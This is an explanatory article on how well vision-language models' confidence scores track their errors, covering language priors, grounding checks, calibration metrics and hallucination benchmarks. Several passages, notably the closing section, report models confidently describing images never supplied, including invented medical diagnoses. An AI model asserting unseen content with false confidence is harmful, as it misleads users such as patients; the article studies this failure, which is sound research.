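# Visual grounding as a check on the confidence of vision-language models

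## Confidence, calibration and visual grounding

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about medical scans. Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which is meant to estimate the chance that the answer is right. The score is useful only if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong.

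*Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding* (Padhi, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a confident error, meaning a wrong answer whose confidence is above the level at which a user would accept it. The researchers took a brain MRI scan from Slake, a collection of medical images with questions and physicians' answers, and asked LLaVA-Med, a vision-language model adapted to medicine, about it. The model kept answering with the lungs and the spinal cord. A common way to estimate confidence is to ask several times and check whether the answers agree, and here the wrong answers agreed. The same pattern of consistent error appeared in 25 of the 75 test cases that the researchers checked by hand, though this was a small sample from one model.

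Anyone who looks at the scan can see that it contains no lung. Padhi and colleagues therefore had a second vision model compare the answer with the picture. This is one of several procedures that score how well an answer is grounded in its evidence. Whether such grounding checks better estimate the chance that an answer is right depends on how the model uses the image to produce the answer.

### How an image enters a language model

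A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text, and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). To feed it a picture, developers convert the picture into vectors of the same length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, did this for LLaVA, an early open model, with a single matrix. A vision encoder $g$, which others had already trained on images and text, turns the image $X_v$ into features $Z_v$, and the matrix $W$ maps the features into the space where the model keeps its word vectors:

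$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

The visual tokens $H_v$ then sit in the model's input beside the words of the question $X_q$. The model produces the answer $X_a$ one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$, on 595,000 images with captions, and left the encoder and the language model unchanged. They then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images.

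According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small two-layer network merges each 2×2 block of image features into one visual token, and the model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896×896 pixels into 4,096 patches, which are then averaged into 256 visual tokens, each covering a square of 56×56 pixels.

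### The language prior

The product above does not force the answer to depend on $X_v$. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the right next word, and when the question alone makes that word likely, the model can get most of the reward without using the image. For example, "How many legs does this dog have?" can usually be answered correctly without seeing the dog. This expectation from text alone is called the language prior. It survives training because it is usually right, but it is also a common source of hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support.

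Researchers test whether models rely on the prior by editing images so that the usual answer becomes false. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, one ordinary and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5. Mean accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the models' wrong answers on the edited images, 77% were the usual count, whereas poor counting would have scattered the errors over several numbers.

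The same experiment casts some doubt on the idea that the words cause the errors. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question with a generic term ("animal" for "parrot"), the results barely changed. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. The models seem to recognise a parrot in the image and then recall how many wings parrots have. Text still has some effect. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports that printing the subject's name in an edited image lowered accuracy by a further two to six points. The distinction matters for any check that blanks out the picture, because an answer recalled in this way would change without the image even though it did not depend on the detail in question.

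Other researchers have removed the image altogether. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models about images they never supplied. Averaged over 20 categories, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four of these models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy with no image. This ratio somewhat overstates how well the models do without images, since it gives full credit for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. It also depends heavily on the questions, so a high score without images reflects the benchmark as much as the model. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it, so those questions could rarely be answered from the text alone.

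Medical images are a harder case because the models are already weaker on them. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, correctly answered 60.8% of questions about unedited medical images. On edited images, it answered 31.5% correctly and gave the wrong answer expected from the prior in 66.3% of cases.

### Three senses of grounding

Grounding is the link between an answer and its evidence. Papers use the word for at least three different links, and a method that tests one may give no information about the others.

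*Location* means the evidence can be found in the image. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) defines visual grounding this way, as the ability to locate and identify objects, regions or concepts from a text description. A model that draws a box around the lung on a chest X-ray has grounded the word "lung" in this sense.

*Dependence* means that the answer changes when the relevant part of the image changes. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) introduces a metric that requires both location and dependence, meaning that the model must identify the objects relevant to the question and rely on them when it answers.

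*Support* means that a source backs the answer. The source is often a document the system has retrieved, such as the leaflet for a medicine shown in a photograph.

A model's answer may not depend on the visual evidence, even when that evidence is easy to locate. Vo and colleagues edited pictures of 68 mammals to have five legs and of 23 birds to have three, then asked five leading models of the time to count the legs. All five had been perfect on the unedited pictures, but their mean accuracy on the edited ones was 2.12%. The information had still reached the vision encoder, since a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output recovered the leg count with 95.26% accuracy. Anyone could draw a box around a dog's fifth leg, yet adding that leg doesn't change the model's answer of "four". A zoology textbook would also support the general claim that dogs have four legs, even though that claim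 is false for the dog in the picture.

A model can locate the right object and still answer incorrectly. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tested models on scenes with many similar objects. Even when a model had located the correct one, it answered the question about it correctly only 34.8–53.3% of the time.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Grounded or Guessing?* that an answer can also be confident and correct while the image contributes nothing to it. If a model is shown an ordinary dog and asked how many legs it has, "four" is correct whether or not the model counted. A check that measures dependence on the image will therefore mark down some right answers. How much harm this does has to be measured, and it will differ between a photo album, where the model's prior is nearly always right, and a clinic, where the unusual finding is the reason for the scan.

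### Where a confidence number comes from

The most direct source of a confidence estimate is token probability. The model computes a probability for every token it writes, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer. Longer answers get lower probabilities because more factors are multiplied, so researchers usually normalise for length, or take the average or the minimum over the tokens. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that a low probability may also reflect properties of language that have little to do with truth. For example, "lungs" and "the lungs" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing. Companies that sell access to closed models also often withhold token probabilities.

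Stated confidence needs no such access, because the user asks the model to write down how sure it is, as a percentage or in words. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) recounts earlier findings that language models place most of their confidence scores between 80 and 100, and that vision-language models are severely overconfident about visual questions. But it also cites a 2023 result that, in models tuned on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than estimates of the token probabilities. It is less clear what determines this number, though Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that it depends little on the model's own written reasoning. A model can write that it ought to recheck, arrive at a wrong answer and still report high confidence.

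Sampling agreement is the method that failed on the brain scan. The user puts the same question to the model many times, with some randomness switched on, and takes the share of agreement as confidence. Simple versions compare the wording of the answers. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced for text models in 2023, compares their meaning and is the best-known form. A separate language model tests each pair of answers for whether each implies the other, and answers that pass go into one cluster. With $p(c \mid x)$ as the probability of cluster $c$ for question $x$, the measure is

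$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers a question 20 times and each answer counts equally. If ten answers mean "brain" and ten mean "lung", the entropy is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the system should report doubt. If all 20 mean "lung", however they are worded, they form one cluster with probability 1 and the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. The entropy would also be zero if all 20 meant "brain".

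All of these numbers come from the model that gave the answer. A strong prior towards "four legs" raises the probability of the token "four", makes repeated samples agree on it, and may well raise the stated confidence too. This is the main argument for using evidence from another source.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence score has two separate virtues. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. In symbols, for every level $q$,

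$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{conf} = q) = q$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ the correct one. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves.

With a finite set of answers nobody can check the equation at every level, so researchers sort answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it mark overconfidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the distances from the diagonal and weights each bin by its size:

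$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{N_m}{n} \, \lvert acc_m - conf_m \rvert$$

Here $N_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, and $acc_m$ and $conf_m$ are the bin's mean accuracy and mean confidence. A lower result is better. Geng and colleagues note that the result is sensitive to the width of the bins and to the spread of samples within them. Bins with few answers also make the diagrams noisy; some peaks in Padhi and colleagues' diagrams come from two or three answers.

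The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is again better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it is a convenient single measure, but it is hard to tell from a high score which of the two is poor.

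AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. For $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones,

$$AUROC = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i \in \text{right}} \; \sum_{j \in \text{wrong}} \left( \mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j] \right)$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

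The standard repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling. Before a model turns its raw scores into probabilities, the user divides them all by one number $T$. Values of $T$ above 1 pull the probabilities towards each other and so lower the confidence in the top answer; values below 1 do the opposite. The user picks the $T$ that fits best on a validation set of questions with known answers. The model's top choice never changes. Where confidence is a single score between 0 and 1, the order of the answers stays the same as well. (With many options per question the order can shift a little between questions, because $T$ acts on the whole list of scores.)

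### An example with 100 answers

Take 100 answers about images. The model gives 50 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 35 of these are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 25 are right. The upper group is off by 0.2 and the lower by 0.1, so

$$ECE = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$$

AUROC compares each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 35 × 25 = 875 pairs. The two are tied in 35 × 15 + 25 × 25 = 1,150 pairs, and each tie counts as half, which adds 575. The AUROC is therefore 1,450 / 2,400, or about 0.60.

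If each answer is a choice between two options, temperature scaling with $T = 2.6$ turns 0.9 into 0.70 and 0.6 into 0.54, and ECE drops to about 0.02. A more flexible rule that maps the two values to 0.7 and 0.5 brings ECE to zero. Both rescalings leave AUROC at 0.60, because the same answers stay in the upper group. (Giving all 100 answers a confidence of 0.6 would also bring ECE to zero, but would lower AUROC to 0.5.) The calibrated values are useful because a user may decide that 0.7 is too low to act on. But a user who accepts the upper group still gets 15 errors in 50 answers, and rescaling cannot identify which answers are wrong.

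Separating the right answers from the wrong ones requires information that the confidence did not contain. Suppose the user runs a grounding check on only the upper group, and it rejects 10 of the 15 wrong answers and, by mistake, 5 of the 35 right ones. The rejected answers move to the bottom of the ranking, and each group's new confidence is its actual accuracy.

| | As given | Rescaled | Rescaled after the check |
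|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence values | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.86, 0.5, 0.33 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.255 | 0.230 | 0.201 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Answers in the top group | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Errors among them | 15 | 15 | 5 |

The gain comes with lower coverage, the share of questions that the system answers when it may decline the rest. A user who accepts only the top group now gets 35 answers instead of 50. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on which answers the check rejects. Rejecting 15 answers from the top group at random would reduce coverage by the same amount but leave ten or eleven errors among the remaining 35, the same error rate as before. A second model with the same prior as the first could do even worse, because it would tend to approve the answers that the prior got wrong.

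## Measuring whether confidence tracks errors about images

In the example with 100 answers, 60 were given as right and 40 as wrong. In practice someone has to mark each answer, and for answers about images this can be harder than the arithmetic that follows. Researchers often avoid the difficulty by asking multiple-choice questions, which a short program can mark. But people also ask these models open questions, and marking those answers takes judgement.

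### Marking open answers

A correct answer can be worded in several ways. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) gives the example of "left ventricle", "the left ventricular region" and "left". A program that accepts only an exact match would mark at least two of these wrong, and a model that gave one of the rejected wordings with high confidence would look overconfident.

Human raters can mark answers but are slow, so researchers often use a judge, a second model that decides whether each answer is correct. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used a judge that had access to the images. People also marked a sample of 300 answers without knowing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with it on 99.0% of them. That is very high, but the benchmarks mostly call for short answers, which are the easiest to mark.

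*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini as a judge but gives it only the prompt and the response, not the image. The judge rates from 1 to 5 how firmly the response asserts something that isn't in the image. It doesn't need the image for this because the test asks only about things that are absent. Without the image, the same judge could not tell which of two confident descriptions fits a photograph.

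Even a few labelling errors can change the measured AUROC. For example, if a confidence score ranks all 60 right answers above all 40 wrong ones, but the judge mislabels 5% of each group at random, three right answers count as wrong and two wrong ones count as right. The measured AUROC then drops from 1 to about 0.95.

Random grading errors like these make a good score look slightly worse. A judge that shares the language prior of the model it grades is a more serious problem. Shown a dog with five legs, such a judge may accept "four" as the number of legs, and the model's high confidence in that answer then counts as good calibration. The results would therefore omit the confident errors that the researchers most want to find.

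### One number for a long answer

Suppose a model describes a street scene in ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the claims are independent, the whole description has only about a 60% chance of being right. The calibrated confidence is therefore 0.95 if the researcher grades each claim separately and about 0.60 if the researcher grades the description as a whole.

A score for the whole answer also cannot show where the error is. *SpanUQ* (2026), which deals with text models, tests methods that give one score per response by copying that score to every passage in the response. True and false passages in the same response then get the same score, so even a perfect detector of bad responses cannot rank one passage above another.

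Researchers can mark smaller units, such as single claims, spans (stretches of text) or tokens. Tokens are the easiest to score because the model already has a probability for each, but a token such as "the" is neither true nor false by itself. Spans are closer to what a reader would underline, but readers may choose different ones. If a caption mentions "a red car" and the car is blue, one reader might underline "red" and another "a red car". *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), another study of text models, reports that annotators often disagreed on the exact boundaries, so it gives partial credit for overlap.

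A single score also mixes different kinds of error. A model asked how much sales grew may misread a bar in the chart, or it may read both bars correctly and subtract badly. *VL-Calibration* (2026) asks the model for one confidence in its reading of the image and another in its reasoning, then combines them with a harmonic mean. Values of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45 in either order, so a user who sees only the combined score can't tell whether to recheck the chart or the subtraction. A grounding check that compares the answer with the picture is unlikely to catch bad subtraction, so a benchmark full of hard reasoning will make the check look worse at finding visual errors than it is.

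### Questions that do not need the image

Many benchmark questions can be answered from their text alone, which makes a model's confidence look better calibrated than it is on questions that need the image. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of which need no image, with a confidence of 0.9 each time. It is right on 90% of those 80 but only 30% of the other 20. Its overall accuracy is 78%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.12, which is fairly mild. On the 20 questions that need the image, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.6.

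The share of such questions can be large. Asadi and colleagues, whose models kept most of their accuracy without images, also trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

They then tried to clean three benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained. On the remaining questions from MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A likely explanation is that the filter kept questions whose text points to a wrong option, and that the model still followed the text when it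 had the image.

The filter also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right about 49% of the time, so a benchmark could lose nearly half its questions even if every one of them required the image. Accuracy on the remaining questions is therefore much more useful for comparing the three models than for measuring how well they interpret images.

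A less drastic precaution is to tell the model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and drop the questions it gets right. However, GPT-5.1 scored lower under this instruction than when Asadi and colleagues left out the image without comment. The precaution would therefore miss some questions that the model can answer from text. An answer also doesn't directly show whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels answers by comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and calls the label a proxy.

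### The constant-confidence trap

A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

The Brier score doesn't fully guard against this. For the constant model it is

$$BS = 0.6 \times (1 - 0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

which is better than the 0.255 of the earlier example before rescaling, although the confidence in that example did carry some information about which answers were wrong.

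A model can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gives 0.99 to each of its 60 right answers and 0.98 to each of its 40 wrong ones, its AUROC is 1. With ten bins its ECE is about 0.39, since all the answers share the top bin and only 60% of them are right. These scores would be very useful to someone who knew to put the cut-off between 0.98 and 0.99, but anyone who took them at face value would trust the wrong answers almost as much as the right ones. A study that reports only AUROC or only ECE can therefore hide a serious fault.

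Real models come close to the constant case. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* found that Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, stated a confidence of 0.87–0.90 whatever its accuracy. On questions that it answered with 88% accuracy it would look almost perfectly calibrated. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, while the model's own token probabilities did so with an AUROC of up to 0.99. (As Yang and colleagues point out, even both measures together can't detect the weak link between stated confidence and a model's written reasoning.)

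### How the test set changes the score

ECE depends on how the confidences are binned. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.72, and 58% of them are right. It gives another 50 a confidence of 0.78, and 92% of those are right. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and ECE is 0.14.

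Using more bins creates a different problem, because each bin holds fewer answers. If a bin has ten answers and the model's true accuracy there is 70%, the measured accuracy will differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average through chance alone. ECE counts differences in either direction as error, so a small test set with many bins will make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated.

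Pooling results can hide calibration errors or inflate AUROC. If a model always gives a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 60% of charts and 100% of photographs, its ECE on an equal mixture of the two is zero. Now suppose a model gives 0.9 to every answer on an easy benchmark and 0.5 to every answer on a hard one, and is right 90% and 50% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each benchmark, but if each has 100 questions, the pooled AUROC is about 0.74 because confidence is higher on the easier benchmark. Pooling over models has the same effect when a strong model is generally more confident than a weak one. It is safer to report results separately for each model on each benchmark.

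The share of accepted answers that are right also depends on how often the model is right overall. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 answers per benchmark, half right and half wrong. Such a pool suits AUROC, which compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each, but it doesn't show how many errors a user would meet. Suppose a confidence threshold accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. In a balanced pool, 78% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right 90% of the time in ordinary use, that figure rises to 97%. The same threshold may therefore behave very differently when an unchanged model is moved from holiday photographs to medical scans.

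### Marking spans in SHROOM-Visions

The largest recent effort to score smaller units is SHROOM-Visions, a competition in which teams built systems to find hallucinated passages in answers about images. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five open vision-language models wrote most of them, and people wrote 1,600 with deliberate errors so that the benchmark would not depend entirely on the errors that current models tend to make. The questions come from collections designed to provoke errors, which include pictures of oddities such as a three-legged cat.

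Annotators marked each span that contained an error and put it into one of five classes: invention (something that isn't in the image), mischaracterisation (something visible but wrongly described), misread text, miscounting, and other errors. The organisers then gave every character a probability equal to the share of annotators who marked it, so a character marked by one of three annotators gets 0.33.

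A competing system had to supply its own probability for every character. The organisers write $r$ for the annotators' values over one answer and $\hat{r}$ for the system's values. Their main score is Spearman's correlation $\rho(r, \hat{r})$, which checks whether the two rank the characters in the same order. They average it over all answers. A second version computes the correlation separately for each class of error, so that a system loses credit for calling a miscount an invention. A third score measures the overlap between the set $R$ of characters that any annotator marked and the set $\hat{R}$ to which the system gave any probability above zero:

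$$IoU = \frac{|R \cap \hat{R}|}{|R \cup \hat{R}|}$$

If the annotators marked characters 11 to 30 and the system marked 21 to 40, the two spans share 10 of the 30 characters they cover together, so the score is 0.33.

The correlation measures something closer to discrimination than to calibration, although Vázquez and colleagues describe it as a reward for well-calibrated confidence. Spearman's correlation depends only on order, so a system could halve all its probabilities and get the same score. It also compares characters only within one answer, so it does not show whether a passage marked 0.8 in one answer is more likely to be wrong than a passage marked 0.4 in another. The target is the share of annotators who saw an error, which is a good but imperfect guide to the truth.

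The 27 teams made 623 submissions. The best systems averaged 0.58 on the correlation, 0.46 when the class had to match, and 0.51 on overlap. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of fine-tuned models that led in French, Italian and Chinese. The order of the teams is uncertain. When the organisers resampled the English test set, the leading team ranked between 1st and 10th in 95% of the samples.

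Between 15.5% and 25.5% of the test answers, depending on the language, have no marked errors. The organisers give a system full credit on these answers if it marks nothing, so a baseline that never marks anything scores exactly that share on all three measures, or 0.26 in Chinese. The best systems score well above this baseline, but the weaker ones may get much of their score from marking nothing, which the submitted systems did in 30.7–46.0% of answers.

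### What one span detector learned

Abebe and Moslem (2026), in *SpanCalib-VLM*, entered a system that joins two detectors. One is a tagger that reads the question and the answer, receives features of the image, and gives every token a probability of being hallucinated. They trained it to match the annotators' shares directly, with a squared-error penalty like the Brier score. The other is a small vision-language model, fine-tuned to list the wrong passages. For each character $k$ the system adds the tagger's probability $P(k)$ to a mark $M(k)$, which is 1 if the vision-language model listed the character and 0 if not:

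$$P_{ens}(k) = 0.55 \, P(k) + 0.45 \, M(k)$$

On 379 English validation answers, which they also used to choose these weights, the system reached a correlation of 0.41 and an overlap of 0.39. On the official English test it reached 0.32 and 0.25. (Abebe and Moslem call the correlation Pearson's where the organisers define it as Spearman's. Halving every probability would leave either one unchanged.)

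A change in the mix of answers probably explains part of the drop in overlap. On the validation set, the overlap was 0.91 for clean answers and only 0.20 for answers that contained errors. About 27% of the validation answers must have been clean to give the overall overlap of 0.39, and they supplied almost two-thirds of that score. Only 15.5% of the English test answers were clean. With the same skill on each kind of answer, the overall overlap would still have fallen to about 0.31, so only the remaining drop to 0.25 reflects a failure to generalise.

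The more important result for visual grounding is that the image helped very little. The tagger alone had a correlation of 0.368 with only the text and 0.369 with the image as well. Removing the image features from the full system did not change its correlation of 0.413 and lowered its overlap from 0.391 to 0.388, though the second detector still received the image. The tagger seems to have learned what hallucinated text tends to look like. That may be useful, but it relies on wording, and Abebe and Moslem report that the tagger sometimes flags elaborate descriptions that are correct. A high score for detecting visual hallucinations therefore doesn't show that a detector has compared the text with the image. Researchers would need to run the detector without the image to find out.

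### How well stated confidence does without a check

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, made some of the earlier measurements on vision-language models, using token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. They compared models before and after fine-tuning on instructions about images. On MMBench, a general benchmark, the ECE of the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA fell from 0.235 to 0.101. Its mean confidence rose from 0.42 to 0.84 while its accuracy rose from 64% to 74%, so the model went from underconfident to overconfident. ECE reflects only the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy because it ignores the gap's direction. The models were also more confident when given a description of the image than when given the image, though fine-tuning narrowed the difference.

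Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, studied stated confidence much more broadly. They asked each model to reason step by step and then give an answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%. The tasks covered university-level questions with images (MMMU-Pro), videos, facts about pictured things (Visual SimpleQA) and mathematics with diagrams (MathVista and MathVision). They sorted the models into three types: ordinary instruction-following models, models that reason at length in text, and models that also work with the image while they reason (only OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini). The table gives accuracy and then ECE, computed with ten bins.

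| Model | Type | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | reasons with images | 73.7%, 0.047 | 73.6%, 0.085 | 56.0%, 0.111 |
| o4-mini | reasons with images | 68.7%, 0.174 | 66.5%, 0.069 | 52.4%, 0.327 |
| o1 | reasons in text | 70.4%, 0.245 | 70.6%, 0.145 | 51.0%, 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | instruction-following | 65.0%, 0.321 | 67.1%, 0.275 | 43.0%, 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | instruction-following | 53.8%, 0.392 | 49.6%, 0.371 | 40.8%, 0.580 |

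Most of the models were badly overconfident, and the two that reason with images were better calibrated than the others. Higher accuracy can't explain all of the difference in calibration. On MMMU-Pro, o3 was only about three points more accurate than o1, but its ECE was a fifth as large.

The figures also roughly indicate the models' average confidence, which can't exceed accuracy plus ECE and equals that sum if a model is overconfident in every bin. For GPT-4.1, the sum is 0.96–0.97 on every benchmark except Visual SimpleQA (where Xuan and colleagues counted only attempted questions in ECE), although its accuracy ranged from 41% to 75%. If GPT-4.1 was overconfident throughout, as the published curves suggest for most of these models, it stated nearly the same confidence on easy and hard tasks. The average for o3 must have been at least 0.69 on MMMU-Pro and at most 0.67 on MathVision, so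 it was lower on the harder benchmark.

The main results are encouraging, but they don't include AUROC, so they don't show whether o3 was less confident in the particular answers it got wrong. The evidence that reasoning with images causes good calibration is also weak, because it comes from two closed models from one company. These models differ from the others in training and in many other ways that OpenAI has not published, and on MathVision o4-mini was closer to o1 than to o3.

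When Xuan and colleagues printed the whole question inside the image, both accuracy and calibration got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini. They also presented the same problems as pictures or as text, for example a function as a graph or as a formula. Across all these problems, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.431 with pictures and 0.200 with text, and GPT-4.1 had 0.216 and 0.131. But o3 was better calibrated with pictures, at 0.037 compared with 0.081 for text. Where calibration is worse with pictures, part of the gap may arise because accuracy is lower while confidence hardly changes.

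One remedy that needs no training is to have the model describe the image and state how sure it is of the description, then use that assessment when answering the question. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-VL 72B on images from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. This is a real improvement, but a model whose confidence still differs from its accuracy by more than 36 percentage points on average isn't safe to rely on.

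### Token probability against stated confidence

In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared token confidence and stated confidence on the same answers. They tested five open models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen option's letter or number, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. For stated confidence, they asked the model to write a percentage for each option. When a model left out the percentage, they filled in 50%, which affects both measures if a model often fails to follow the format.

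| Model and benchmark | Token ECE | Token AUROC | Stated ECE | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 0.076 | 0.913 | 0.060 | 0.697 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 0.284 | 0.740 | 0.217 | 0.590 |
| GPT-4o, ConBench | 0.123 | 0.905 | 0.084 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, MMBench | 0.044 | 0.904 | 0.376 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ConBench | 0.093 | 0.857 | 0.387 | 0.359 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its token confidence, but its token confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a user could repair the calibration of token confidence by rescaling it. On these three benchmarks, token confidence had the higher AUROC for all seven models. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's stated confidence did worse than chance, meaning it tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

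The pattern did not hold everywhere. On MMMU-Pro, stated confidence ranked answers better for several open models, and the AUROC of InternVL2.5-4B's token confidence fell to 0.32. Dang and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of the task. Difficulty may be part of the cause, but some of the figures look odd. GPT-4o's token ECE was 0.55 on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. The precision-recall scores published beside it imply that GPT-4o got only about 21% of these questions right, while the much smaller MiniCPM-V 2.6 got about 79%. A fault in reading or matching GPT-4o's answers seems a more likely cause than hard diagrams. If so, the labelling problem also affects multiple-choice questions, which should be easy to mark.

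Dang and colleagues then combined the two kinds of confidence, their agreement and two measures of how sharply the model prefers one option. They fitted a formula that gives each answer $i$ a score $f_i$, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Finally they added the same number $\delta$ to every score, chosen so that the mean confidence equals the accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(f_i + \delta) = \text{accuracy}$$

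Adding $\delta$ can lower ECE but never changes the order of the answers, so any gain in AUROC must come from combining the two scores. For the five open models on MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, the whole procedure lowered ECE in all 15 cases compared with the better of the two original scores, but AUROC fell in seven of them, by as much as 4.5 points. The method therefore mainly improves calibration. It also requires knowing the model's accuracy, which is unknown for a new kind of image until someone has marked a sample of answers.

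Small changes to an image can make token confidence unreliable, which these clean multiple-choice results can hide. Khanmohammadi and colleagues made such changes while keeping the model's written answer exactly the same, and found that confidence could change enough to rank wrong answers above right ones. They tested four open models on three benchmarks, using seven confidence measures read from inside the model. On the unchanged images, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. They deliberately looked for harmful changes, so ordinary photographs won't usually have this effect. Still, the same answer to the same question doesn't guarantee the same confidence, and a good AUROC on a benchmark holds only for images like those in the benchmark.

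### Evidence on closed frontier models

There is more evidence about the newest closed models' confident language than about their confidence scores. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, among other models, described images that were missing. The models did this more often when the researchers added instructions of the kind that benchmarks often use. Most models then answered 90–100% of the time as though they could see the image.

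The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images they had not supplied, making 200 requests each for a brain scan, chest X-ray, heart trace, tissue slide and skin photograph. The model named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or refused, and its invented diagnoses included heart attacks and skin cancer. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive an alarming diagnosis with no sign that the upload had failed.

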